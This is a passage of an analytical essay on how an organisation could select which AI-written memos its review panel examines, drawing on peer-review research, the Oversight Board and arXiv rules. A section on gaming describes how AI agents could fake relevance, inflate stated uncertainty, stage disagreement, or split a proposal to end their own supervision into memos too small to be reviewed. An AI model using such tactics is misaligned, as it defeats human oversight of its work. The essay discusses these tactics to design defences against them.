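Deadlines also affect the order. The organisation might fill 16 places at the start of the month and hold four for urgent memos that arrive later. If none arrive, those four places go to the next memos on the list.

For each argument, screeners record their estimates and one sentence explaining the choice, such as "Passed over because the board will delay whatever the verdict." They can then update the ranking without starting again, and others can later compare the estimates with what happened.

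Screeners should re-rank whenever someone makes or cancels a decision, moves a deadline, or returns a verdict on a shared premise. If a board postpones a release, for example, memos about that release lose their places in the ranking. For a deliberation already under way, screeners should count only the remaining hours, because the panel can't recover the hours it has spent. Suppose the panel has used 40 of 60 hours on a memo with an expected gain of 3.8 when another memo arrives with an expected gain of 0.1 per hour. Finishing the first memo would yield 0.19 per remaining hour, so the panel should finish it. If the board has cancelled the decision, finishing would yield nothing and the panel should stop.

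### Four ways to combine the criteria

Ranking by gain per hour uses only one criterion. An organisation that doubts its estimates may want to combine several, which it can do in at least four ways. A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. A product multiplies the scores together. A strict order of priority ranks memos by one criterion and uses the others only to break ties. Reserved places give part of the panel's time to the top memos on each criterion.

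The table below scores six invented memos from 0 to 10 on each criterion. All have passed the relevance test, and the panel has time for two. The weighted sum gives every criterion the same weight, and the strict order starts with value of information. An organisation with 20 places could reserve five for each criterion, but this one has only two, so it reserves one for influence and one for novelty this month and leaves the other criteria for next month.

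| Memo's claim | Influence | Value of information | Novelty | Disagreement | Selected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The present safety tests are good enough for the next release | 10 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Reserved places |
| B. Release to selected customers is safe enough | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | Sum, product |
| C. Good behaviour on short tasks says little about long ones | 0 | 9 | 9 | 8 | Sum, strict order |
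| D. Publishing the model's weights would do little harm | 2 | 10 | 2 | 1 | Strict order |
| E. A new definition of agency deserves a research grant | 1 | 2 | 10 | 5 | Reserved places |
| F. A second team should check the AI critics | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Product |

The weighted sum selects C with 26 points and B with 23. A high score on one criterion can make up for a zero on another, so the sum selects C even though nobody on the board has read it. The result also depends on the weights, and no evidence yet shows which weights are right. If influence counted three times as much as each of the other criteria, the sum would select A and B. The sum also counts the same uncertainty more than once, because a good estimate of the value of information already reflects the uncertainty that novelty and disagreement indicate.

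Multiplying the scores selects B (1,080) and F (625), because it favours memos with no low scores. C's product is zero because its influence is zero. If one board member opened C and its influence rose to 1, its product would be 648 and it would displace F. Such a small change shouldn't decide which memo the panel examines. Multiplication makes sense when a benefit depends on every factor. For example, examining a memo gains nothing if either the chance of a mistake or the loss it would cause is zero. Influence is different, because the panel can bring a neglected memo to the board's attention.

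The strict order selects D and C. It would be the right rule if screeners could estimate the value of information accurately, since that value is what the organisation wants to gain. But the survey by McCaslin and colleagues suggests that the difference between a 10 and a 9 may be noise. Screeners could instead sort memos into broad bands and rank them within each band by disagreement. C and D would both be in the top band, with C first.

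Reserved places go to A and E, which score only 3 and 2 for value of information. This rule guarantees that every criterion affects the selection, but it can waste places on memos that score well on only one criterion. A minimum score reduces the waste. If every memo needed at least 5 for value of information, B would be the most influential memo left and C the most novel.

A mixture seems most sensible. The organisation could give 12 of its 20 places to the memos with the highest expected gain per hour, reserve six for memos that meet a minimum value of information (two each for influence, novelty and disagreement), and leave two for random audits. The reserved places protect against bad estimates, so an organisation with better estimates would need fewer of them. Nobody has compared these rules on AI-written arguments, so the split is a judgement.

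### How much a weak screen can add

Any of these rules relies on a quick look to bring useful memos to the panel. You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, calculates the most that such a look can contribute. In the model, people screen many records cheaply and verify a few of them carefully. Some records are informative, which means that verifying them reduces uncertainty about the question of interest. Screening gives only a hint about which records these are. The main result is

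Gain ≈ I_ver · B(p + c√(JK/B)).

The symbols mean the following:

- Gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.
- I_ver is the number of bits that verifying one informative record provides on average.
- K is the number of records screened, and B is the number verified.
- p is the share of all records that are informative.
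- J is the quality of the screening, measured as the number of bits it provides about whether a record is informative. A useless screen has a J of zero.
- c depends on how the screening scores are distributed and is at most √(ln 2 / 2), or about 0.59.

Dividing the gain by I_ver gives the expected number of informative records among those verified. In the invented case, K is 500 and B is 20. Suppose that p is 0.02, so that ten of the month's memos would teach the organisation something if the panel examined them. Choosing 20 at random would find 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 of these useful memos on average. With a very weak screen, where J is 0.001 bits, the most the panel could expect is

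20 × (0.02 + 0.59 × √(0.001 × 500 / 20)) ≈ 2.3.

If J is 0.01 bits, the limit is about 6.3. A screen with that J is still weak, because a perfect screen would provide about 0.14 bits per memo when 2% of memos are useful. A relevance test that kept 100 of the 500 memos, including all ten useful ones, would provide about 0.05 bits per memo. Choosing 20 of those 100 at random would find two useful memos on average.

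The square root comes from a limit on how much information a choice can give about a memo's usefulness. If screeners choose memos only by their screening results, their choices can't contain more of this information than the results do, which is J bits per memo. Only one memo in 25 goes to the panel, so being chosen can provide at most 25 × J bits about a memo's usefulness. By Pinsker's inequality, this information can raise the share of useful memos among those chosen by at most 0.59 times the square root of the number of bits.

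These limits may be far above what a real screen achieves. If the scores follow a bell curve, You's approximation for the simple policy of verifying the highest-scoring records gives about 0.6 useful memos for the weaker screen and 1.1 for the stronger one. The approximation becomes too low as screening improves, so the true figure for the stronger screen is probably somewhat higher, but still well below 6.3.

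The shape of the score distribution matters because the panel sees only the highest-scoring memos. On a bell curve, the best memos score only slightly higher than those just below them, while in a heavy-tailed distribution a few score far higher than the rest. Suppose the agents wrote 2,000 memos instead of 500, with the same share of useful ones, and the panel still had 20 places. By the same approximation, the number of useful memos that screening gains over random choice would rise by about 24% with bell-shaped scores. With scores from a Pareto distribution, a common heavy-tailed model, it would rise by about 75% if the exponent were 4.

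You suggests checking whether doubling the number of screened records noticeably improves the best few candidates. If it doesn't, further screening is unlikely to help much. How screeners mark memos may also affect the shape of the score distribution. Averaging many vague marks out of ten tends to produce a bell curve. Asking critics to look for something specific, such as a contradiction with a premise the board relies on, might give most memos a score near zero and a few a very high one.

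The model leaves out several problems that an organisation would face. It has no adversaries who write memos to resemble the useful ones. Verification in the model always reveals whether a record was informative, whereas a panel can read a useful memo and miss the point. The records are also independent, but ten useful memos from the same agents might all contain the same lesson. Finally, the model measures gain in bits without considering stakes, so a bit about a $2,000 travel grant counts as much as a bit about releasing a dangerous AI model. The formula is therefore better for judging whether a screen is worth having than for choosing which memos to examine.

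Most memos never reach the panel, and the organisation has to treat them according to their screening marks. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model how well scores track true worth when reviewers can check only some claims. They define verification pressure as

Λ = R × C / B.

R is the number of claims that arrive in a period, C is the number of hours needed to check one decisively, and B here means the total checking capacity, not a number of records. For the panel, Λ is 25, so it can examine 1/Λ, or 4%, of memos. If a deliberation is only half decisive, the effective value of C doubles to 120 hours and the share falls to 2%.

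In their model, the correlation between a paper's score and its true worth is

ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² × r),

where q is the share of claims that reviewers check and r compares the variance of errors in the unchecked scores with the variance of true worth. If the two variances are equal, ρ is 0.72 for a panel with 20 places and 0.74 for one with 40. Halving the variance of the errors while keeping 20 places raises it to 0.83. Better screening would therefore improve the marks as a whole more than a panel twice the size. But the model assumes that checks fall on claims at random. A panel that chooses the most consequential memos gets more from its hours than this correlation shows.

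You and colleagues argue against training AI reviewers to predict human scores, because this produces more scores without any more checking. They want AI systems to act as hostile auditors and produce evidence that other people can inspect. For a memo with no data or code, that evidence could be an objection to a particular step, with a counterexample. A screener can much more easily judge whether such an objection applies than whether a score of six out of ten is right.

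### Two-stage selection in practice

In one informal proposal for AI-written alignment papers, a vote selects papers, an annotator comments on them, someone revises them, and a committee decides whether to approve the result. People or AI models could fill any of these roles. Revising the papers before the committee meets is useful because it can remove ambiguities. But the proposal doesn't specify what voters should look for, and without criteria they would probably favour papers that are easy to read and agree with. Asking voters which decision a paper could change would make the vote more like a relevance test.

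Journals could instead sort papers by type. Texas A&M University's *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review* (2026) describes a plan by Jay Maddock and Meg Patterson of its School of Public Health. AI systems would review simpler studies, such as one-time surveys and systematic reviews, and journals would label these papers or publish them in a companion journal. People would review complex work, including experiments, qualitative studies and studies of research methods. They would also review a random sample of the AI-reviewed papers, and journals would use any discrepancies to recalibrate the system.

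This could save reviewers a lot of time in a field with many routine studies. It would help less with conceptual outputs, because most of them resemble the work that Maddock and Patterson would leave to people, and the plan has no rule for choosing among those. Patterson also mentions that the US National Institutes of Health limits each lead researcher to six grant applications a year. Journals can't easily do the same, because there are thousands of them and nobody tracks submissions across them all. The organisation in the invented case controls its own agents and could limit them to 100 memos a month. The panel would then examine 20% of the memos, but the limit would help only if the agents were good at judging which memos to write.

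*Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) proposes dividing each paper between human and AI reviewers instead of sorting papers. Authors would submit a 1,500-word brief and an appendix of any length. Human reviewers would read the brief and judge whether the work is worthwhile, the approach is convincing, and the likely gains justify the effort. AI models would check the appendix by recalculating statistics and rerunning the code, and the human reviewers would see the resulting checklist next to the brief.

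Short briefs would suit screening, since one person could read all 500 in 50 hours at six minutes each. The appendix is a problem because a conceptual memo has few statistics to recalculate and no experiment to repeat. Kostakos would put the whole essay in the appendix and have the brief state what the essay argues and why that matters. People would then judge the essay's importance without closely checking its reasoning, even though the reasoning needs group deliberation. Kostakos calls the proposal a provocation and leaves open who would audit the AI models.

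Meta's Oversight Board has used two-stage selection on a much larger scale. The Board is an independent body that reviews decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to remove posts or leave them up. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) reports that people and Meta submitted 558,235 cases in 2024. The Board issued 65 decisions that year, about one for every 8,600 submissions. Of these, 32 were standard, 31 were summary and two were expedited. In its first round, in 2020, the Board chose six cases from more than 20,000.

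The Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024) describes how the Board selects and decides cases. Staff filter the submissions using the Board's criteria, read the remaining cases, and prepare a longlist. A committee of at least five Board members, rotated every three months, cuts this to a shortlist. Meta's lawyers may then remove cases that the Board's bylaws make ineligible, such as those that could expose the company to criminal liability. The committee discusses the rest and chooses which to take, by consensus if possible and otherwise by simple majority. Each chosen case goes to a panel of five, which also aims for consensus but can decide by majority. The whole Board reviews the draft decision and can vote to send the case to a new panel.

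Spending one minute on each submission in 2024 would have taken more than 9,300 hours, so the filter probably removes most cases before anyone at the Board reads them. Staff give the committee statistics on the cases left off the longlist as well as those on it. These statistics can't show whether an individual case deserved a hearing, but they let the committee notice if, say, the filter has removed almost every case from one region, and change the specific criteria.

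The Oversight Board's *Overarching Criteria for Case Selection* (2024) asks for cases that set precedents, matter to public discourse and affect many people. It also lists seven priorities, including elections, armed conflict and automated enforcement. An earlier set of criteria included a case's difficulty and whether Facebook had applied the relevant rule consistently. Difficulty and inconsistent application are both signs of an unsettled question. Neither document gives the criteria numerical weights. The Board's committee combines them by discussion, which lets it notice unusual cases but makes its choices hard for others to reproduce.

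The Board can affect far more posts than it reviews by choosing cases that set precedents, much as a panel can affect forty memos by examining a premise they share. After a case about an altered video of President Biden, the Board recommended that Meta label content made or altered with AI. Meta began doing so in May 2024, and over 29 days that October, Facebook users viewed more than 360 million labelled items. The Board reports that it has made 317 recommendations since 2021 and that Meta has implemented, is working on or says it already does 74% of them. These figures show that the chosen cases had consequences, but not whether another selection rule would have found better ones.

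The criteria also call for diversity of region and language. Scoring each case separately can't ensure this, because diversity depends on which other cases the committee has chosen. In 2024, 33% of submissions came from the United States and Canada and 3% from sub-Saharan Africa, so a random draw of 65 cases would include about two from sub-Saharan Africa. Screeners face the same issue if most of the month's memos are about one release, and they can deal with it by reviewing the whole selection before they confirm it.

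Meta's power to remove cases would be risky to copy. The bylaws restrict it to ineligible cases and staff keep statistics on its use, but the company still has a say in which of its own decisions the Board reviews. In the invented case, the team that wants to release a model may have a good reason to withhold a memo from the panel, such as that it describes a security weakness. Someone outside that team should decide whether the reason is good enough, and the record should include the memo and the reason for removing it.

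## How a selection rule changes what gets written

Screeners look for signs that an argument deserves examination, such as a named decision, a new premise or a split among critics. These signs become less reliable once selection brings a reward, because authors then have a reason to produce them even when the argument doesn't deserve examination.

Suppose 100 of the month's 400 distinct arguments are relevant to a decision. At first, the agents name a decision in 80 of those 100 memos and in 30 of the other 300. A memo that names a decision then has a 73% chance of being relevant (80 out of 110). If the agents learn to name a decision in every memo, the chance falls to 25%, the same as for a memo picked at random.

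A selection rule can change what agents write even if nobody plans the change or tells the agents what the rule is. A developer who trains agents on reviewers' approval strengthens whatever features the approved memos had in common. Staff who reuse the prompts behind last month's selected memos do the same thing more slowly.

In research publishing, at least one sign of quality has already reversed. More sophisticated writing was linked to a higher chance of publication among manuscripts that people wrote themselves, but it is linked to a lower chance among those written with help from language models. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites this finding by Kusumegi and colleagues to support the view that editors' first impressions are becoming less informative.

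### Ways to game each criterion

An AI might open a memo about the definition of agency by claiming that next month's release depends on it, to make the memo look relevant. Asking board members what would change their vote exposes such a claim if it is false. This question works less well if the AI names something vague instead of the release, such as "our general approach to risk", because nobody can say what would count as changing it.

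An agent can easily manipulate the value of information if screeners rely on its own estimates. In the earlier funding example, an agent that lowered its stated confidence from 80% to 40% would make the panel appear eighteen times as valuable. It could also exaggerate the loss from a wrong choice. People or critics with no stake in the memo should make both estimates.

An argument can be made to look new by renaming an old premise, which a comparison of premises should catch. A subtler method is to add a new premise that the argument doesn't need. A screener can test for this by removing the new premise and checking whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, the earlier verdict still applies.

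The simplest way to stage a controversy is to write an ambiguous sentence that critics will read differently. Screeners can detect this by asking critics to restate the claim. An agent can also include a debatable side remark, so that critics split over the remark while agreeing about everything that matters. Screeners should check whether the conclusion depends on the disputed point. If the same team runs the agents and the critics, it could instruct one critic to object, so someone else should choose the critics.

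### Arguments written to avoid the panel

These tricks help a memo reach the panel, which is useful to an author if the panel's approval would influence the board. Other authors do better if the board acts on a memo that the panel never examines. A team that wants to release a model might present a major change as routine, use familiar wording and leave out anything that critics could dispute. Such a memo scores low on novelty and disagreement, and its stakes look small.

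Avoidance is probably more dangerous than exaggeration, because the panel never reads a memo that avoids selection by understating its importance. A memo that exaggerates its importance wastes a place, but the panel can discover the exaggeration by reading it.

An author can also split a risky claim into parts that are each too small to be selected. Suppose a memo argues for ending close supervision of the AI agents. It has a 10% chance of being unsound, and acting on it would then lose 200 units, so perfect information about it is worth 20. The author replaces it with ten memos that each recommend one small relaxation. Each has the same 10% chance of being unsound and a possible loss of 20, so perfect information about it is worth only 2. If the last of the panel's 20 places goes to a memo for which this information is worth 3, the panel would have examined the original but will examine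 none of the ten. The board still takes the full risk if it adopts all ten recommendations.

The earlier case of forty memos with a shared premise had the same structure, though nobody had arranged it. Here too, screeners can examine the shared premise. They should also add up the possible losses from all memos over several months that move the organisation in the same direction, because an author can spread the memos out.

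The kind of gaming that appears depends on what the organisation rewards. If developers reward agents whenever the panel selects a memo, training favours exaggeration. If they reward agents whenever the board adopts a recommendation, and the panel sometimes blocks adoption, training favours avoidance. Rewarding only the memos that the panel accepts would discourage both to some extent, but it would also train agents to persuade the panel. It would also provide only 20 verdicts a month to learn from.

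### Why cheaper writing can reduce verified knowledge

Peter Achim, an economist at the University of York, asks how much even the best possible selection rule can achieve when authors imitate useful work, a behavior that You's screening model does not include.

In the model, only the researcher knows how promising their own work is. Each researcher chooses the scope of a submission, which stands for any visible feature that takes effort to produce and raises the work's potential value, but also takes reviewers longer to check. Before anyone submits, the editor commits to a rule that sets how deeply reviewers will examine work of each scope, and chooses the rule that yields the most verified knowledge. Volunteer reviewers decide how much time to give before they know which papers they will receive, and they give more when an average hour of reviewing establishes more knowledge.

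Scope separates strong work from weak because strong researchers gain more from scrutiny. Their claims are more likely to survive it, so they will do extra work to obtain it. A weak researcher stays with a modest submission as long as

extra value of the deeper review ≤ extra cost of the larger scope.

In an invented example, deeper review is worth 12 units of effort to a strong researcher and 5 to a weak one, and getting it requires 40 extra pages. If each page takes 0.2 units, the 40 pages take 8, so only the strong researcher writes them. If AI cuts the effort to 0.05 units a page, the 40 pages take 2, and the weak researcher writes them too. The editor could bring the total back to 8 by requiring 160 extra pages, but reviewers would then have four times as much extra material to check.

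The editor can also discourage imitation by giving ambitious submissions less review and modest ones more. Under the best rule in Achim's model, strong work gets less scrutiny than its contribution to knowledge would justify, weak work gets more, and strong researchers have to take on more scope than is efficient for reviewers. As submissions become easier to produce, keeping any fixed advantage for ambitious work eventually takes more reviewer time than any given budget allows. The editor then has to shrink the difference in treatment or treat everyone alike.

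To show that verified knowledge can't keep rising, Achim compares two dates, both after production has become very easy. By then, the editor's only remaining constraint is the need to keep weak researchers from imitating strong ones. A rule that prevents imitation at the later date would also have prevented it at the earlier one, when imitation was harder. The earlier editor could therefore have verified just as much with the later rule, and possibly more with a different one.

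Reviewers volunteer fewer hours when an average hour of review establishes less knowledge, and this makes the loss larger. In one version of the model, if 1% more reviewer time would raise verified knowledge by 0.5%, the loss is a third larger than it would be if reviewers' hours were fixed.

The result applies only once production costs have fallen below some threshold, and even then verified knowledge may level off instead of continuing to fall. It levels off if the editor ends up treating all researchers alike, because further drops in production costs then have no effect. It keeps falling if stronger work takes relatively less reviewer time to check in a broad format with less depth, because the editor then always has a reason to keep separate categories and must keep spending reviewer time to stop weak researchers from entering the wrong one.

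If the editor could observe quality, making research easier to produce would never reduce verified knowledge or reviewers' hours. Both versions have the same number of researchers, so the loss comes from the editor's inability to observe quality rather than from a larger number of submissions. Society might gain overall even when verified knowledge falls, because research is easier to produce.

Achim considers four remedies:

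- Better checking tools, such as automated checks of code or calculations, reduce the time reviewers need.
- Preliminary information that authors can't manipulate lets the editor tell strong work from weak without demanding more scope.
- Fees that rise with scope replace the cost that AI has removed. In the invented example, a fee of 4 for the larger submission would bring the weak researcher's cost to 6, more than the 5 they would gain, while the strong researcher would still pay. A flat fee affects who submits at all, but it doesn't stop imitation among those who do.
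- Researchers could pay for the reviewer time they use. This would require some way to pay for careful reviewing, because payment by the hour or by the report doesn't reward care.

In the invented case, the organisation could copy the third remedy by giving each team a monthly allowance of deliberation requests and deducting more for longer memos. Teams would then have a reason to nominate only memos they believed in. This assumes that teams can tell which memos are good, as Achim's researchers can, and that they want the panel to consider their memos. The deduction gives authors who would rather avoid the panel another reason not to request deliberation, so the organisation should also examine memos that nobody nominated, without deducting anything for them.

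### What happened at one journal

*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of how authors respond when writing takes less effort. It analysed all 6,957 first submissions that *Organization Science*, a management journal, received from January 2021 to February 2026, and estimated the amount of AI writing in each abstract with a commercial detector called Pangram.

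The journal received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. ChatGPT was available for a year of the earlier period, so the full increase may have been larger. There were fewer submissions with little or no AI writing and more with higher levels of it. The abstracts also became harder to read.

The following figures cover submissions after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

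| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The last figure may rise, because 46 of the 473 papers in that group had been neither rejected nor invited to revise. Even so, editors clearly preferred papers with less AI writing, and they probably didn't know which papers those were. Papers with higher AI scores were rejected more often even when their abstracts were equally readable, so poor prose doesn't fully explain the difference. But when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the AI score no longer had a significant effect on decisions. Authors who rely heavily on AI may submit weaker papers with or without it.

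The journal's records also suggest that rewards affect what people submit. The University of Texas at Dallas ranks business schools by how much they publish in 24 journals, including *Organization Science*. After the ranking began in 2005, some schools published far more in those journals than before. The researchers matched 48 of these schools with 48 others that had similar publication records before 2005 but responded less. After ChatGPT appeared, the schools that had responded to the ranking increased their AI-assisted submissions more than the others did. All the schools had access to the same tools, so the difference is consistent with some authors using AI to meet a target. Gartenberg and colleagues warn that their measure of incentives is noisy. In WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Lamar Pierce, proposes that universities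 judge scholars by their best few contributions instead of counting publications. He acknowledges that such judgements are subjective, which is why some universities prefer to count.

The study also shows the limits of AI detectors. In an independent test by Jabarian and Imas, Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 human texts and missed between 0.45% and 3.8% of AI texts, depending on the model that wrote them. That is accurate enough to measure trends across thousands of papers but less useful for judging one paper, partly because some papers with low-scoring abstracts had high-scoring main texts. The study therefore reports only aggregate results.

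Pangram can't detect whether an author used AI for background research or code, whether an argument is sound, or whether the person who submitted it understood it. It would not help in the invented case, because AI agents wrote all 500 memos.

### Falling back on reputation

When readers can tell less about a submission's quality from its content, they often look at who sent it. Many institutions had relied on the effort of writing to keep the number of submissions manageable. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) reports that the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped accepting new submissions in 2023 because it was receiving so many generated by AI. In BMJ's *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026), a long-serving editor of the journal *Bioethics* describes authors who send two or three article-length manuscripts a week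 on a wide range of topics.

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models what readers do when writing becomes cheap and checking does not. An author's reputation, ρ, is the probability that their paper is correct. A reader can ignore the paper, trust it, or check it at a cost c. Using a correct result gains V, and using an incorrect one loses D. Checking is worthwhile only if

c ≤ ρV and c ≤ (1 − ρ)D.

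The first condition makes checking better than ignoring the paper, and the second makes it better than trusting it.

Suppose V is 1, D is 2, and readers give up 0.3 elsewhere to check a paper. They check authors with reputations between 30% and 85%, ignore those below and trust those above. As more papers compete for the same attention, readers give up more to check each one. At 0.5, they check only authors between 50% and 75%. At two-thirds, they check nobody. They trust established authors with reputations above 67% without criticism and ignore everyone else, including newcomers.

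AI could lead readers to check papers by a wider range of authors again, but only if it cuts the time needed to check a paper by a larger proportion than it cuts the effort of writing one.

In an experiment that Kuhle cites, Huber and colleagues (2022) sent referees the same paper but varied which co-author, if any, it listed. Of the referees who saw only a junior co-author's name, 65% advised against publication. The share fell to 48% among those who saw no name, and to 23% among those who saw only the name of the senior co-author, a Nobel prizewinner. These referees had all agreed to review the paper, so reputation can matter even when people check the work.

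In the invented case, relying on reputation would let memos from a trusted model or team reach the board without examination. A mistaken memo about a release could then escape scrutiny because its source had a good record on easy questions. Reputation can also become outdated when a developer changes the model but keeps its name.

### arXiv's rules

In October 2025, arXiv, a server where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, introduced a rule that selects by source. It stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review, which leaves the choice to journals and conferences. Position papers argue for a view, so they are the papers most like conceptual outputs.

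Kuhle objects that this brings the biases of peer review into a channel that could correct them. The concern is greatest if AI models do the reviewing. Suppose careful researchers reach the right answer to a question 80% of the time, while papers that copy an AI model's answer are either all right or all wrong. If the model is wrong, the careful papers still form a correct majority as long as the copies make up less than 37.5% of the literature. If an AI reviewer makes the same mistake and accepts only half the papers that disagree with it, that limit falls to about 17%. If it accepts fewer than a quarter of them, the wrong answer wins even when nobody copies the model, because fewer correct papers get through than papers that share its mistake.

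The model represents each paper as a vote on a question with two answers, which describes most position papers poorly, but it does show a risk for triage. If AI critics approve memos that agree with them, agents trained on the critics' approval will write more such memos, and dissenting memos will become rarer and rank lower.

arXiv has also made it harder to post without a connection in the field. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that since 21 January, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their own field. An email address from a reputable institution used to be enough.

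In May 2026, arXiv announced a penalty for authors who don't check text a language model wrote for them. According to 404 Media, the evidence has to be incontrovertible, such as made-up references or a leftover comment from the model to the user. The penalty is a one-year ban, followed by a further condition on later submissions. The Next Web reports that authors can appeal, and that a section chair must confirm each decision. It also describes research that found that one in 277 papers in early 2026 had at least one fake reference, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. AI reduces the effort of writing a careless paper, but it doesn't reduce this penalty. However, the rule catches only the most obvious carelessness, so a memo with real references and a bad inference would pass.

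Most recently, arXiv decided to limit how many papers an individual can submit (Jones, 2026, *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?*). This again gives authors a reason to be selective, because each submission uses up a place that could have gone to another paper. The limit treats all authors alike, so newcomers still have a chance. But a group can get round it by submitting under different members' names.

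A respected source's name, like the other signals, becomes less informative once people are rewarded for borrowing it. Outsiders have already submitted papers to arXiv in the name of a scientific collaboration without telling it, according to arXiv's Sigurðsson in CERN Courier.

### A human sponsor for each paper

In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt argue that philosophy journals should judge papers by their excellence, whoever or whatever wrote them. They imagine a philosopher, Bob, who wakes to find that he has written an excellent paper in his sleep. They think a journal should publish it, because journals exist to spread excellent philosophy, and how the paper came about doesn't change how good it is.

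Under the proposed Sponsorship Model, one or more people read each AI-written manuscript, check its citations and vouch for it when they submit it. If the paper turns out to be bad, readers can hold these sponsors responsible, along with the editors.

Sponsorship alone wouldn't keep the number of papers down if one person could sponsor a hundred a year, so Eva and colleagues strongly recommend a limit. They suggest that journals could cap the AI-written papers they review each year, allow each philosopher to sponsor only one a year, require at least three sponsors per paper, or bar sponsors from submitting their own work to the same journal for a year. The last option is closest to Achim's fees. A philosopher who gives up a year of submissions to the journal to support a paper probably thinks highly of it.

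The organisation in the invented case could let 60 staff members each sponsor one memo a month. That would produce a list of 60 without a formula, though each sponsor would have to read several memos to choose well. Sponsors might also favour memos that support their own projects. The organisation could reduce this by publishing each sponsor's record of panel verdicts. But a sponsor who wanted a good record would choose safe memos over uncertain ones, and the panel is often most useful for the uncertain ones.

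### Whether the author should matter

In July 2026, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions because of their source, though he doesn't oppose all use of language models in writing. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes his argument at length. He agrees that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who wrote it, but readers have to decide what to read before they know which arguments are sound, so they need "evidence about evidence". In his view, an expert's authorship is evidence that a text's view deserves attention, and would be even if a language model had produced exactly the same words.

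Schwitzgebel also thinks that human experts write better than language models about subjects they know, because their choice of words reflects distinctions they may not be aware of making. Approving a model's draft doesn't have the same value, since a reader easily accepts a word that is only roughly right. This is a problem for the Sponsorship Model, because a sponsor may sincerely vouch for a paper without having examined its wording closely.

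The funding example shows how much knowing a memo's source could help with triage. If 40% of memos from one source are sound but only 10% from another, a panel is worth 7.2 units on a memo from the first source and nothing on one from the second, and a screener can tell the memos apart without reading them. Patrick Lin, in a comment at Daily Nous, defends ignoring AI-assisted posts for a similar practical reason: people already have more to read than they can manage, and someone with an AI model can produce arguments faster than anyone can answer them.

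Leiter Reports (2026) gives a different reason, which is that philosophy, like literature, expresses a particular person's history and outlook, so it matters where an idea comes from. That may be a good reason for a journal to publish only work by people. It has little bearing on a board that needs to know whether a model is safe to release, because a mistaken argument does the same harm regardless of whose outlook it expresses.

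Other philosophers replied to Schwitzgebel at Daily Nous. Eli Alshanetsky agrees that an expert's choice of words is valuable evidence, but objects that journals have no public way to verify who wrote a paper. They would have to rely on authors' promises and editors' impressions, which would favour people the editors already trust and weaken anonymous review. Dale Miller argues that acceptance by a leading journal is already strong evidence that a paper is worth reading, so who wrote it matters much less. Another commenter answers that published papers still vary greatly in quality, and that the author has usually thought about the topic longer than the reviewers have.

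Miller's point suggests a limit on using a memo's source in triage. The source is most informative before anyone has examined the memo, and becomes less informative with each objection that critics raise and test. Screeners can reasonably use an author's record to decide which memos to read first, but they have much less reason to use it to overrule a specific objection or to skip examining a memo that the board is about to rely on.

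If one model wrote all 500 memos, its overall record also can't help screeners choose between them, because every memo gets the same score. Screeners could keep separate records for forecasts, safety arguments and grant recommendations, but with 20 verdicts a month, they would need a long time to learn which kinds of argument the model gets right.

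## Kinds of argument that the ranking passes over

Even if nobody gamed the ranking, the panel would not examine 480 of the month's 500 memos. Some would miss out by chance, perhaps because a tired screener underestimated them or because the month had 20 better candidates. Others would miss out because a criterion always ranks their kind of argument near the bottom.

The difference matters more as the months pass. Suppose agents write a new memo making the same argument every month for two years. If each memo has a 4% chance of reaching the panel, the chance that at least one does is 62%, and doubling the panel's places raises this to 86%. But if a criterion always puts the argument in the bottom half, it will never reach the panel, whether there are 20 places or 40. To tell these situations apart, screeners can ask whether another reader, another month or a clearer draft would have changed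 the result. If not, the criterion is probably the cause.

### Arguments that match no decision or option

An argument about a question that nobody has scheduled for a decision fails the relevance test, and it may stay on the waiting list until events have settled the question. For example, a memo might argue that developers should agree, before anyone builds a very powerful AI system, on who may correct it. No board has a vote scheduled on this, so the memo waits. By the time a vote is due, the company that built the system may already control how it is corrected and have little reason to share that control.

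Postponing a question is often harmless. One commenter on Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), a post about which problems deserve researchers' time, thinks most philosophical questions about AI could wait until developers have built a powerful system, as long as people can still correct it. The question of who makes the corrections is harder to postpone, because the answer determines who can act on what people learn later.

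An argument can also concern a pending decision but favour an option that nobody has proposed. The value of information compares only the options that screeners have listed. Suppose a board can release a model to everyone for a gain of 10 or to selected customers for a gain of 8. A memo argues for cancelling the model and moving its staff to another project, which would gain 30 if the argument is sound and nothing if it is not. The argument has a 20% chance of being sound and no bearing on which kind of release is better. With only the two releases on the list, examining the memo is worth nothing. If screeners add cancellation, perfect information about the memo is worth

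0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 − 10 = 4.

Doing nothing is easy to leave off the list because no team is working on it, and a long pause in AI development might be missing for the same reason. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), Dai's list of problems he has tried to make easier for others to understand, includes the idea that each extra year of a pause might be worth more than the last, because AI could cause disaster in many separate ways. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five unsolved problems, each with an independent 50% chance of causing a disaster, and researchers solve one in each year of the pause. The chance of avoiding disaster is 3% with no pause, 6% after one year, 50% after four and 100% after five. A board that compared immediate release with a one-year delay would see a gain of only three percentage points, and a memo arguing for a five-year pause would match neither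 option.

A standing question about whether to continue the current strategy would cover stopping altogether, but screeners can't list an option nobody has thought of.
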